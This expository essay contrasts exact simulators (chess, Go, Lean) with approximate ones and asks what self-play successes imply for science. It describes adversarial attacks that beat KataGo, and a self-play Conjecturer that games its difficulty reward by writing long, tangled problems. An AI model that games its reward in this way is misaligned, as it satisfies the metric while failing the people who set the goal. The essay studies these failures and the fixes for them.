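# When a simulator is the world and when it only approximates it: what self-play successes imply for scientific discovery

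## What it means for a simulator to be the world

A computer program that plays chess produces real chess, because its moves are legal or illegal in the same sense as moves on a wooden board. A program that simulates a storm produces only numbers describing wind and rain. Both programs take a state, apply some rules and return the next state. But studying the chess program teaches us about chess, while the storm program directly teaches us only about itself, and we need a further argument to draw conclusions about the weather.

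This distinction matters in practice because many AI systems learn by acting inside simulators of one kind or the other, and some have found things there that no person knew. In board games, formal mathematics and much of software, the simulator can be the thing being studied. In physics, chemistry and the social sciences, it is a model of that thing, and a finding may hold only in the model. Successes in games have led people to expect discoveries in the sciences, and whether that expectation is justified depends on how similar the two settings are.

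A *simulator* is a program that returns the next state, and often a score, for any action an agent tries. The *target system* is the part of the world that the simulator's builders want it to represent. In an *exact domain*, such as chess, rules fix all the facts and the simulator applies those rules in full. In an *approximate domain*, such as chemistry, the facts don't depend on the rules the simulator applies, so the simulator can get them wrong. *Model error* is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the target system does.

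### Why chess is exact and billiards is not

In *Semantic engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1981) classed games like chess as formal systems, meaning games in which players manipulate tokens according to rules. The tokens, the starting position and the moves allowed from any position define such a game. His example is peg solitaire, in which thirty-two pegs fill every hole but the centre one on a cross-shaped board. The player jumps a peg over its neighbour into an empty hole, then removes the neighbour, aiming to finish with one peg in the centre.

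Peg solitaire is self-contained, since the weather, the economy and a fire in the building make no difference to the game. Politics and courtship are not self-contained, because almost anything could turn out to matter to them. The game is also definite, because a peg is either in a hole or not, and finitely checkable, because a player can tell whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things. Haugeland called a system with all three properties digital. In his 1985 book, excerpted in Indiana University's *Some quotes from John Haugeland's 'Artificial Intelligence'*, he used the word more narrowly, for systems whose players have methods of reading and writing tokens that can succeed absolutely, and he listed "finitely playable" as a separate requirement. The Open University's *Formal systems*, a teaching text built on his account, illustrates absolute success with a chess knight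 that stands carelessly near the edge of a square but is still on that square without qualification.

Definiteness matters for simulators because it allows the same game to be played with different materials. Solitaire stays the same game if the pegs are replaced with marbles, or with helicopters on a large enough board. Haugeland also described a game with two baskets and thirty-three dominoes, each bearing a letter and a number, in which players move dominoes between baskets in threes. Although it looks nothing like solitaire, every legal switch of three dominoes matches a legal jump if each domino stands for a hole and being in the starting basket stands for holding a peg. He called two systems formally equivalent if their positions pair off one to one, their starting positions correspond, and whenever a player can get from one position to another in one system, a player can make the corresponding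 change in the other.

A chess program and a wooden chess set are two realisations of the same system, so the program doesn't imitate the set. Blindfold chess is another realisation, in which the players don't need to see a board. *Tools for Mathematical Ludology* (2019) compares it with the standard game to separate the levels at which one can describe a game.

Billiards has rules, but the result of a shot depends on physical details they leave out, such as the exact position and spin of the balls, the nap of the cloth and the bounce of the cushions. A difference of a fraction of a millimetre can turn a pot into a miss. A billiards program therefore has to estimate friction and elasticity, and a shot that works on the screen may fail on the table.

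Haugeland compared two kinds of poker money. One is chips worth a hundred, ten and one. The other is tablespoons of coloured sand with the same values, and each measurement may be off by two per cent. A player can bet exactly 613 units in chips. In sand, the error on the six hundreds can be about twelve units, four times the value of the three ones, so there is little point in including them. In a long calculation, small errors like these feed into later steps and can grow, but chips introduce no such errors.

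A domain counts as exact only if the simulator applies its rules in full. Knowing the equations that atoms obey is therefore not enough to make a simulation of physics exact, because a computer may be unable to solve them. Haugeland wrote that a single large molecule could have too many interdependent parts for any computer of 1981 to simulate reliably in reasonable time, and that one rat contains more molecules than there would be minicomputers if they filled the volume of the Earth. Computers are far more powerful now, but researchers who search for new materials still mostly rely on density functional theory, which only approximates the quantum mechanics they know.

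People can invent a game, know its rules exactly, and still have much to discover about it. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody can read the answer off them. Haugeland estimated that a player has about 31.6 legal options per turn, so one move by each side yields roughly a thousand combinations. There are 10^15 combinations five moves ahead and 10^120 over a typical game of forty moves, while fewer than 10^18 seconds have passed since the universe began.

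### Rules that create an activity

The philosophers John Rawls, in the 1950s, and John Searle, in the 1960s, drew a distinction that explains why the chess program has nothing to get wrong. Some rules regulate behaviour that would exist without them, as table manners regulate eating, while others constitute the activity they govern. Without the rules of chess, moving a carved horse is only moving a piece of wood. Rawls's example was baseball, where anyone can swing a bat at a ball, but nobody can strike out unless the rules are in force. He contrasted such rules with rules of thumb, which summarise what has usually worked.

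Chess has both rules of thumb and rules that define the game. Haugeland's example of a rule of thumb is "Never trade your queen for a pawn," which an occasional brilliant sacrifice breaks without harm to the game. Moving a bishop along a rank is illegal, and the rule against it still holds if someone tries.

Laws of nature belong in neither group. They describe what happens, and as Haugeland remarked, particles have neither choice nor difficulty in obeying them. When a storm departs from a meteorologist's equations, the meteorologist has to correct the equations or the instruments, because the storm cannot break a rule. Whether the rules or the behavior must be corrected when they disagree seems to be the most useful test of which side a domain falls on.

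When an event conflicts with a rule, whether people reject the event or revise the rule is probably the most useful test of whether a simulator of that domain is the world or only approximates it.

A chess program can still have bugs. If it lets a king castle out of check, it runs a slightly different game, but a programmer can find the error by comparing the code with the rulebook, without measuring anything. Whether a simulator is exact also depends on what it is used to study. A program that implements the rules of chess exactly is at best a model of chess players, whose play also varies with time pressure, nerves and form on the day.

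### Checking the computation and checking the model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) describes two kinds of checks that engineers and climate scientists perform on a simulation. *Verification* means checking whether the program's output comes close to the true solutions of its equations, and whether the code carries out the intended algorithm. For example, a storm program divides the air into boxes and time into steps, so its builders refine the grid to see whether the output converges. *Validation* means checking whether the equations represent the target system well enough for the purpose, mainly by comparing output with observations. A chess program needs only verification, because the rules it implements define the game.

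Simulations are often hard to validate well because people tend to use them where observations are scarce. The philosopher Wendy Parker, whose work the encyclopedia entry discusses, complained that much validation amounts to comparing output with data side by side. She wanted modellers to ask whether the simulation would have been unlikely to give its result if the hypothesis were false. In 1994, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues objected to the word "validation" because they thought it would encourage overconfidence.

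Eric Winsberg argues that modellers usually settle for equations a computer can handle instead of starting with the right ones, and sometimes choose equations so that errors of calculation cancel out. A successful simulation therefore shows that the model and the solution method work in combination, but nobody can certify either one separately. If Winsberg is right, a good match with past data gives limited assurance once an AI system pushes the simulator into conditions where the errors no longer cancel.

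Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, doubt that any of this is new. They say that a researcher using a simulation first establishes a conclusion about a stand-in system and then applies it to the target system. Experimenters do this too, when they expose mice to smoke to learn about human cancer or test a scale model of a wing in a wind tunnel. This seems correct, and it helps show why chess is unusual. A chess program's results are already about chess, so the second step is unnecessary.

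### Surprise and confounding

In *Experiments versus models*, Morgan (2005) draws on economics to explain why a laboratory result should count for more than a simulated one, even if experiments also use stand-ins. An experiment recreates part of the world in the same materials, while a mathematical model builds an artificial world from different ones. A model can surprise the economist who built it, but she can in principle trace the surprise to what she put in. An experiment can also confound her by producing a pattern that existing theory cannot explain.

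Her example is a classroom market that Edward Chamberlin described in 1948. He gave students cards that made them buyers or sellers and set their price limits, using numbers from a standard model of supply and demand, and let them bargain in pairs. The average price was lower than the model predicted, and the number of sales was higher. Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium. The experiment worked because the students were free to trade in ways the model didn't predict. If his rules had forced them to trade as the model required, he would have got the equilibrium and learned nothing about whether markets reach it.

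A simulation can represent a system better than an experiment that uses the same materials as the system. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a simulation of the solar system built on good celestial mechanics represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. But confidence in that simulation rests on centuries of observations that could have shown the theory to be wrong.

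Morgan's distinction needs some care in exact domains. A game of chess cannot refute the rules of chess, but it can refute a theory about how to play, such as grandmasters' opinion of an opening. A chess program can test such opinions because it contains the game itself. A storm program contains only equations that describe a storm, so an agent exploring it may overturn beliefs about what the equations imply but cannot produce evidence that the equations are wrong.

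### Learning inside a simulator

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent observes a state, picks an action and receives the next state and perhaps a reward. At first it acts more or less at random. The training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to higher total reward become more likely, including early actions whose benefit only showed up much later. This can take millions of attempts, so a fast simulator is very valuable. In *self-play*, the system generates its own experience by playing against, or setting tasks for, copies of itself, so the opposition improves as the learner does. AlphaZero learned Go and chess this way, from the rules and without human games.

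The *verifier* determines whether an attempt succeeded. It may be the rules of a game, a proof checker, a test suite or a laboratory measurement. The *specification gap* is the difference between what the verifier checks and what people wanted checked. Haugeland saw this problem early. A chess computer can follow its rules of thumb flawlessly and still play badly, so whether it has made a mistake depends on which result one specifies. Checkmate is easy to define, but he noted that even describing the desired result takes a major effort for good poetry or ordinary conversation.

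Training also changes how much a simulator's errors matter. Suppose a simulator scores a thousand equally good candidate designs, and its errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero. The top-scoring design will rank first only because of error, and its score will be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. With a million candidates, the figure is about 4.9, because a larger search finds larger errors in the same simulator. Real candidates differ in merit, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine, but the score alone isn't enough to determine how much.

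### Three things that have to be right

Whether a domain is "simulable" or "verifiable" involves at least three questions, which people often treat as one. The answers can differ within the same domain.

For a simulator to be the world, its transition rules must be exact. A robot that learns to walk in a physics simulator may be scored sensibly, by distance covered, and still fall over in a real corridor because the simulator has the floor's friction wrong.

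Even when a simulator's rules are exact, its score may not match what people want. A chess program trained under the correct rules to capture as many pieces as possible would learn to pursue captures and neglect the king. Its discoveries would all be true of chess, but they would be of little use to someone trying to win.

Knowing who the other participants are matters less in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because a best strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. That guarantee no longer holds when there is a third player or when the players share an interest. For example, two copies of a driving system might learn together to keep left and never collide, but that record would not predict how one of them would fare on a road where people keep right.

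A new chess opening found in a simulator is a discovery about chess. But when a system finds an alloy that exists only in a calculation, the result may reflect the alloy itself, the approximation behind the calculation, or the scoring rule that selected it, and running the same simulator again won't show which.

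## Go and chess, where the rules are the whole domain

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Experts had expected computers to need at least another decade to beat the best players. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul, as Plaat (2026) recounts in *Learning to Play*.

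AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between people. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). After 40 days, it had also overtaken the version that beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Within two months, AlphaZero applied a slightly simplified method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

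### The training loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which uses one neural network. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a number v, between −1 and +1, that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. Its parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

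Before each move in training, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search* of 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path through a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree. The program adds that position, gets the network's estimate of its value, and uses the estimate to update the averages for the positions along the path.

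A formula decides which way each simulation goes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, write it out for programs of this family. From any position, the walk moves to the next position c with the highest value of

Q(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

Q(c) is the average value found so far at c and the positions after it, P(c) is the probability the network gave to the move leading to c, n(c) is the number of times the search has visited c, and N is the total number of visits across all available moves. The constant α sets the weight of exploration. On the opponent's turn, the search subtracts the exploration term from Q(c) and chooses the move with the lowest result.

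Suppose α is 1 and the search has made 100 visits below a position. One move has an average value of 0.2, a probability of 0.5 and 80 visits, so it scores about 0.26. A second move has an average value of 0.1 and a probability of 0.1, but only 4 visits, so it scores 0.30. The next simulation therefore goes to the second move. If two more visits leave its average unchanged, its score drops below that of the first move and the search switches back.

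All of this depends on an exact simulator. AlphaZero's code applies the rules to compute the position after each imagined move, exclude illegal moves, recognise when a game has ended and score it. If the code got a capture wrong three moves into a line, the rest of the search along that line would start from a position that cannot arise. The network's value estimates also contain errors, but Silver and colleagues point out that averaging over many positions tends to cancel them. Averaging would be less likely to cancel an error in the rules, because the error would recur in every line where the same situation came up.

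The program then chooses a move at random, in proportion to the visits each one received, and does the same for the other side. It also adds some noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it occasionally tries moves that the network rates as hopeless. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the quantity

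(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts. If the network valued a position at 0.6 and the player then lost, this term equals 2.56. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match π, the share of search visits each move received. The third term keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

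The search usually selects better moves than the network's first guesses, because it takes account of what can happen several moves later. Training the network to imitate those choices gives the next search a better starting point. But the network's output could match the search's perfectly while both were wrong about who was winning. Only the results of finished games, which the rules determine, prevent this.

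Silver and colleagues made one small change to the rules by stopping chess and shogi games that exceeded a maximum length and scoring them as draws.

AlphaZero trained for 9 hours on chess (44 million games), 12 hours on shogi (24 million) and 34 hours on Go (21 million). Training was this fast because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In Go, it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Eric Jang* that a few thousand dollars of rented computing now does what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars.

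### Learning the rules instead of being given them

AlphaZero uses the exact rules to generate the positions that its search examines and to score the games it plays. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's MuZero, which replaces the rules in the search with learned functions. One converts the board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a candidate move and returns the next hidden state, along with any points the move should earn. A third produces move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. A hidden state need not correspond to a real board, as long as it leads to accurate predictions.

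MuZero still plays real games. During training, it starts from a position in a recorded game and runs its learned model forward through the next five moves of that game. At each step, it compares the model's predictions with the search's recommendations for that point in the game and with the game's final result. A model that wrongly treats a group of stones as safe will predict wins in games that are losses under the rules, and training will correct the error if such games come up.

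MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Its learned model still worked well when MuZero searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. On 57 Atari video games, MuZero set a new record, but extra search helped much less and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate for the Atari games.

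The requirement for discovery is therefore weaker than it first appears, because a system can search with a model it has learned. But it still needs results from the real game, and a great many of them. A version of MuZero designed to use less data used 200 million frames for each Atari game, or about 39 days of continuous play at sixty frames a second. A computer can easily supply that, but the need for so many trials was one reason some researchers doubted in 2018 that such methods would work outside games.

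### Why a new move is a discovery about Go

In its second game against Lee, AlphaGo made a play, now known as Move 37, that went against centuries of accepted wisdom. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about creative AI systems, cites the move in discussing whether AI can produce new knowledge or only interpolate between its training examples. It concludes that systems trained by reward can produce new knowledge, because the reward favours whatever wins, even if no person has ever played it.

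The claim that AlphaGo's Move 37 was strong is a generalisation about how games go after it. The evidence is the lines AlphaGo searched and the games strong players have played, all of which are real Go. This evidence is not proof, because self-play only estimates the result of perfect play.

Self-play can produce unconventional strategies without human examples. AlphaGo had studied human games, which may have contributed to Move 37, but AlphaGo Zero had never seen one, and Silver and Hassabis reported that it too came up with unconventional strategies. During its training, AlphaZero found for itself, and often played, each of the twelve openings most common in a large database of human chess games. Because people and the program separately reached many of the same conclusions, it is easier to take the program seriously where they differ.

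However, a discovery that stays inside a network is of limited use to people. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes an attempt to extract some chess knowledge from AlphaZero and teach it to people. The researchers worked with the network's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a position and producing its outputs. Using pairs of contrasting examples and convex optimisation, they looked for weighted combinations of these numbers, called directions, that represented a concept. They kept concepts that were both new to human chess and teachable.

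Four grandmasters then studied how AlphaZero played in positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. Four people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, and learning to pick AlphaZero's moves teaches someone about chess only to the extent that those moves are good. Still, the grandmasters could use what they had learned directly in tournaments.

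There may be more such knowledge to extract. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper layers. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. A more mundane explanation is that the deeper layers drop information that no longer matters once a move is nearly settled.

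### Which rules of Go?

At the end of a game of Go, human players agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and remove those stones before counting. If they disagree, they play on. Identifying dead stones takes judgement, so programs usually train under Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply mechanically. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. As Jang explained to Patel, this means one stranded stone that any human player would call dead can change the score.

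Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program, or *adversary*, against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the territory KataGo had surrounded. KataGo then passed without capturing those stones. The adversary passed too, which ended the game, and it won on the Tromp-Taylor count because the stones were still on the board. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's.

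Human players would have removed the stranded stones and awarded KataGo the win, and some people objected that the program had learned to pass as people do. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play and that it lost under the rules it was configured to use. Both points seem fair, since KataGo made a real mistake under the stated rules but would have won with the same final board under the rules most people use. KataGo had also trained under a mixture of rule sets, and its developer, David Wu, estimated that the rule set used in these matches accounted for between a few per cent and 20 per cent of its training data.

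An exact domain is therefore a particular rule set, and "Go" refers to several rule sets that nearly always agree. The adversary searched for a position where they disagree. Writing out the full rules is enough to define the domain exactly in Go, but it wouldn't be in a game like Diplomacy, where players also have conventions that no rulebook contains.

### Positions that self-play had not covered

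Wang and colleagues next barred KataGo from passing too early, which stopped the attack completely. They then trained a new adversary that gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The *cyclic attack* does not depend on scoring conventions, and it works even against a program that searches deeply. It beat KataGo in 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to outplay any professional. With ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and won more than 90 per cent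 of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

KataGo's simulator had no error for the attack to exploit. Every position KataGo trained on was legal, and every game was scored correctly. But a game of Go has at most about 300 moves, so a training run the size of AlphaZero's covers roughly six billion of the game's approximately 10^172 positions. The network has to generalise to the rest. In self-play both sides use the same network, so if it misjudges rings of stones, neither side will try to trap one and the mistake won't lose games.

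In theory, idealised self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The cyclic attack shows that real training can stop far short of that and still produce a program that beats every professional. The attack also shows a limit to what one can learn from such a program's evaluations. KataGo's 99 per cent estimates were wrong, even though it had perfect access to the rules. A line of play that the program has followed to the end is much better evidence than its evaluation of an unfamiliar position. The mistake is easy to expose, since anyone can play the game out and see the ring captured.

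### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence against new attackers, along with two other defences. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced the usual convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might have caused the weakness, because a rule learned from small groups might fail on large rings.

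Newly trained adversaries defeated all three defences. In the results below, the number of simulations is the amount of search allowed to the program under attack. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 KataGo is superhuman with only 64 simulations.

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" | 91% |
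| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 512 | Cyclic, new adversary | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule makes illegal.

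The defences did make attacking harder. The new adversary that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defender won only 4 per cent when the defender used 4,096 simulations. Protecting a program against any one fixed attack was also easy. But each defence failed to carry over to slightly different rings, although people find all the variants about equally easy to handle.

With the network design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that only plays its equal has little reason to explore strange positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of this idea in the video game Street Fighter, another exact domain. Population methods produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but an opponent trained to exploit them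 still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time.

### Where people stand in 2026

The weakness is now common knowledge among professionals. In an August 2026 livestream, Ke Jie said people can beat the best Go programs by playing chaotic, weak-looking moves, even after giving the program nine stones, according to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 had he known this. His claim is plausible, though nobody can check it because DeepMind never released the program. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier attack by Timbers and colleagues on a replica of AlphaZero, which lost 65 per cent of games while using 800 simulations per move.

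Pelrine could give a KataGo bot nine stones and still win by playing strangely, but Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo with ordinary play. Shin won their July 2026 match by two games to one, winning the last game by 11.5 points, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. His handicap was worth about 17 points. He also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game he chose an opening that settled much of the board early, and then protected his lead.

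## Formal mathematics, where a proof checker decides

KataGo's 99 per cent estimates could be wrong because they relied on its network's predictions about positions nobody had played out. Even a hundred won games are only evidence that a move was good. A formal proof, by contrast, derives a statement from axioms by steps that each follow a fixed rule. A computer can check every step, and if they are all correct, the statement definitely follows from the axioms.

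A published proof normally skips steps that an expert reader can fill in, and referees occasionally miss a gap that nobody can fill. Lean, a programming language created by the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura, is designed for writing definitions, statements and proofs with no gaps.

### A two-line theorem

This theorem, adapted from an example in slides by de Moura, says that the square of an odd number is odd:

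```
theorem odd_square (n k : ℕ) (h : n = 2*k + 1) : ∃ m, n*n = 2*m + 1 :=
  ⟨2*k*k + 2*k, by rw [h]; ring⟩
```

The first line states that if n and k are natural numbers and n = 2k + 1 (so n is odd), then n² = 2m + 1 for some m. The second line proves this by setting m to 2k² + 2k, replacing n with 2k + 1, and confirming by algebra that the two sides are equal. For example, if n is 3, then k is 1 and m is 4, and 9 = 2 × 4 + 1. If the proof set m to 2k² instead, Lean would reject it, because m would be 2 in this example and 9 is not 2 × 2 + 1.

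Instructions such as `rw` and `ring` are *tactics*, small programs that build pieces of a much more detailed proof. A separate program, the *kernel*, checks that proof against Lean's logical rules. A bug in a tactic can make a proof fail, but it can't make a false theorem pass as long as the kernel works. The kernel is small compared with the rest of Lean, so people need to trust much less code.

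De Moura compares proving a theorem in Lean to playing a computer game. The assumptions and the goals still to prove make up the position, tactics are the moves, and the player wins when no goals remain. Players can also use any theorem in Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives Mathlib as the main reason for choosing Lean over its rivals.

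Lean is an exact simulator in the same sense as a chess program, but learning in it is harder. The rules of Go limit a player to a few hundred moves each turn, whereas a Lean tactic can take any expression as an input, and nothing in the position above suggests the expression 2k² + 2k. A game of Go also ends with a winner when both sides play at random, so a beginner always gets a result to learn from. Random tactics almost never finish a proof, and all failed attempts at a hard theorem get the same score of zero.

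### How AlphaProof learned

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published its method in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean, with changes made mostly to address the shortage of successful proofs.

AlphaProof first needed formal problems to train on, and writing them in Lean by hand is slow. DeepMind used a language model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical prose, and AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Some translations were bound to be wrong. A mistranslated problem is still usable for training because it is a definite question in Lean, and the kernel checks proofs of it just as reliably. But it differs from the original problem, and it may be trivial or have no proof.

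AlphaProof then trained by searching for proofs. Its network suggests tactics for a partial proof, and a tree search explores where they lead. *AlphaProof Paper*, Rigby's notes on a blog post by one of the system's developers, describes how the search differs from AlphaZero's when a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proof. Induction, for example, requires proving that a property holds for zero and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The search scores a split by its hardest part, because the goal isn't proved until every part is. When the search finds a proof that Lean accepts, training makes the network more likely to suggest the tactics in it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark for AI provers, reports runs of an updated AlphaProof with 3 billion parameters, using either 1,000 or 16,000 simulations per problem.

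If a problem was still too hard, AlphaProof trained again specifically for that problem. A language model wrote variants of it, hundreds of thousands according to Boulay, Moulin and Chai. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave examples in an interview, summarised in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2024), such as the same statement restricted to even numbers, to rational numbers, or to numbers below some bound. AlphaProof ran its learning loop on the variants and the original together, so it could learn from proofs of the easier variants while every attempt at the original was failing.

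At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a companion system solved a geometry problem. Together they reached the silver-medal standard, although people had translated the problems into Lean by hand and the systems took days, while contestants get hours. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), by April 2026 two other systems had each solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and AI provers had produced Lean proofs for open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

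### Posing theorems as well as proving them

The language model that wrote AlphaProof's problem variants did not learn which variants helped. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) also trained the model that writes the problems. They started with 5,000 machine-translated problems at school to undergraduate level and removed about a third, which a language model judged impossible to prove because of translation errors, leaving 3,323.

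In each round, a model called the Solver makes eight attempts at every problem. For each problem it has never solved, a second model, the Conjecturer, writes a simpler related one, which the Solver also attempts eight times. Lean checks every attempt, and the Solver learns from the successful proofs. The Conjecturer gets no reward for a problem that the Solver never solves or that is among the easiest 30 per cent of the batch. Otherwise its reward is one minus the Solver's success rate, which is 7/8 for a problem solved in one of the eight attempts and 1/2 for a problem solved in four.

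That reward measures difficulty, and a problem can be difficult without teaching the Solver anything useful. Over a long run, the Conjecturer increasingly wrote long, tangled statements. The share with conclusions made up of several alternatives joined by "or" rose above 80 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent among the original problems, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. The Solver had more solvable problems to train on than before, but it made slower progress on the problems the researchers cared about.

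Lean had checked all of those proofs correctly. The specification gap was in the reward for posing problems. To fix this, Bailey and colleagues added a third model, the Guide, which scores each new problem for its relevance to the unsolved one and for how cleanly it is stated. They multiply this score by the difficulty reward, so a convoluted problem gets a low reward even if its difficulty suits the Solver. With the Guide in place, the new problems stayed about as short and simple as the originals.

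The Guide's benefit was modest. By extrapolating the learning curves, the researchers estimated that the system would eventually solve 67.1 per cent of the problems with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 per cent. Giving the Conjecturer an unsolved problem as a target mattered more. When they removed both the target and the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. A Conjecturer that never learned, as in AlphaProof, did better than the version without both, but worse than either version that learned with a target, because the Solver soon learned to solve every problem that Conjecturer could pose.

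The Solver's training could also fail. Under one common training method, its attempts became so similar that it solved nearly every problem either every time or never. The Conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning too. Training the Solver only on problems it solved at most half the time kept its attempts varied and fixed this.

After 200 rounds, the Solver, with 7 billion parameters, had solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters solved in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the Solver, which had made millions of attempts by then. Better evidence for self-play is that it solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. But some of the judgment about which problems were good came from people. Bailey and colleagues read the generated problems during a long trial run, noted their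 flaws and wrote the Guide's instructions to address them.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the four-dimensional sphere

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson attributes AI's early success in mathematics and programming to the fact that both fields have self-contained ways to check answers, which training needs, 凤凰网 reported. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and had fully stated its results in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem, from mathematical physics, followed in October.

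The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude.

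*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, which contain around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The argument is based on a method that proved an analogous result for curves over finite number systems. That method used polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point, a property with no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating this property. He chose not to publish a prose draft of more than 250,000 pages.

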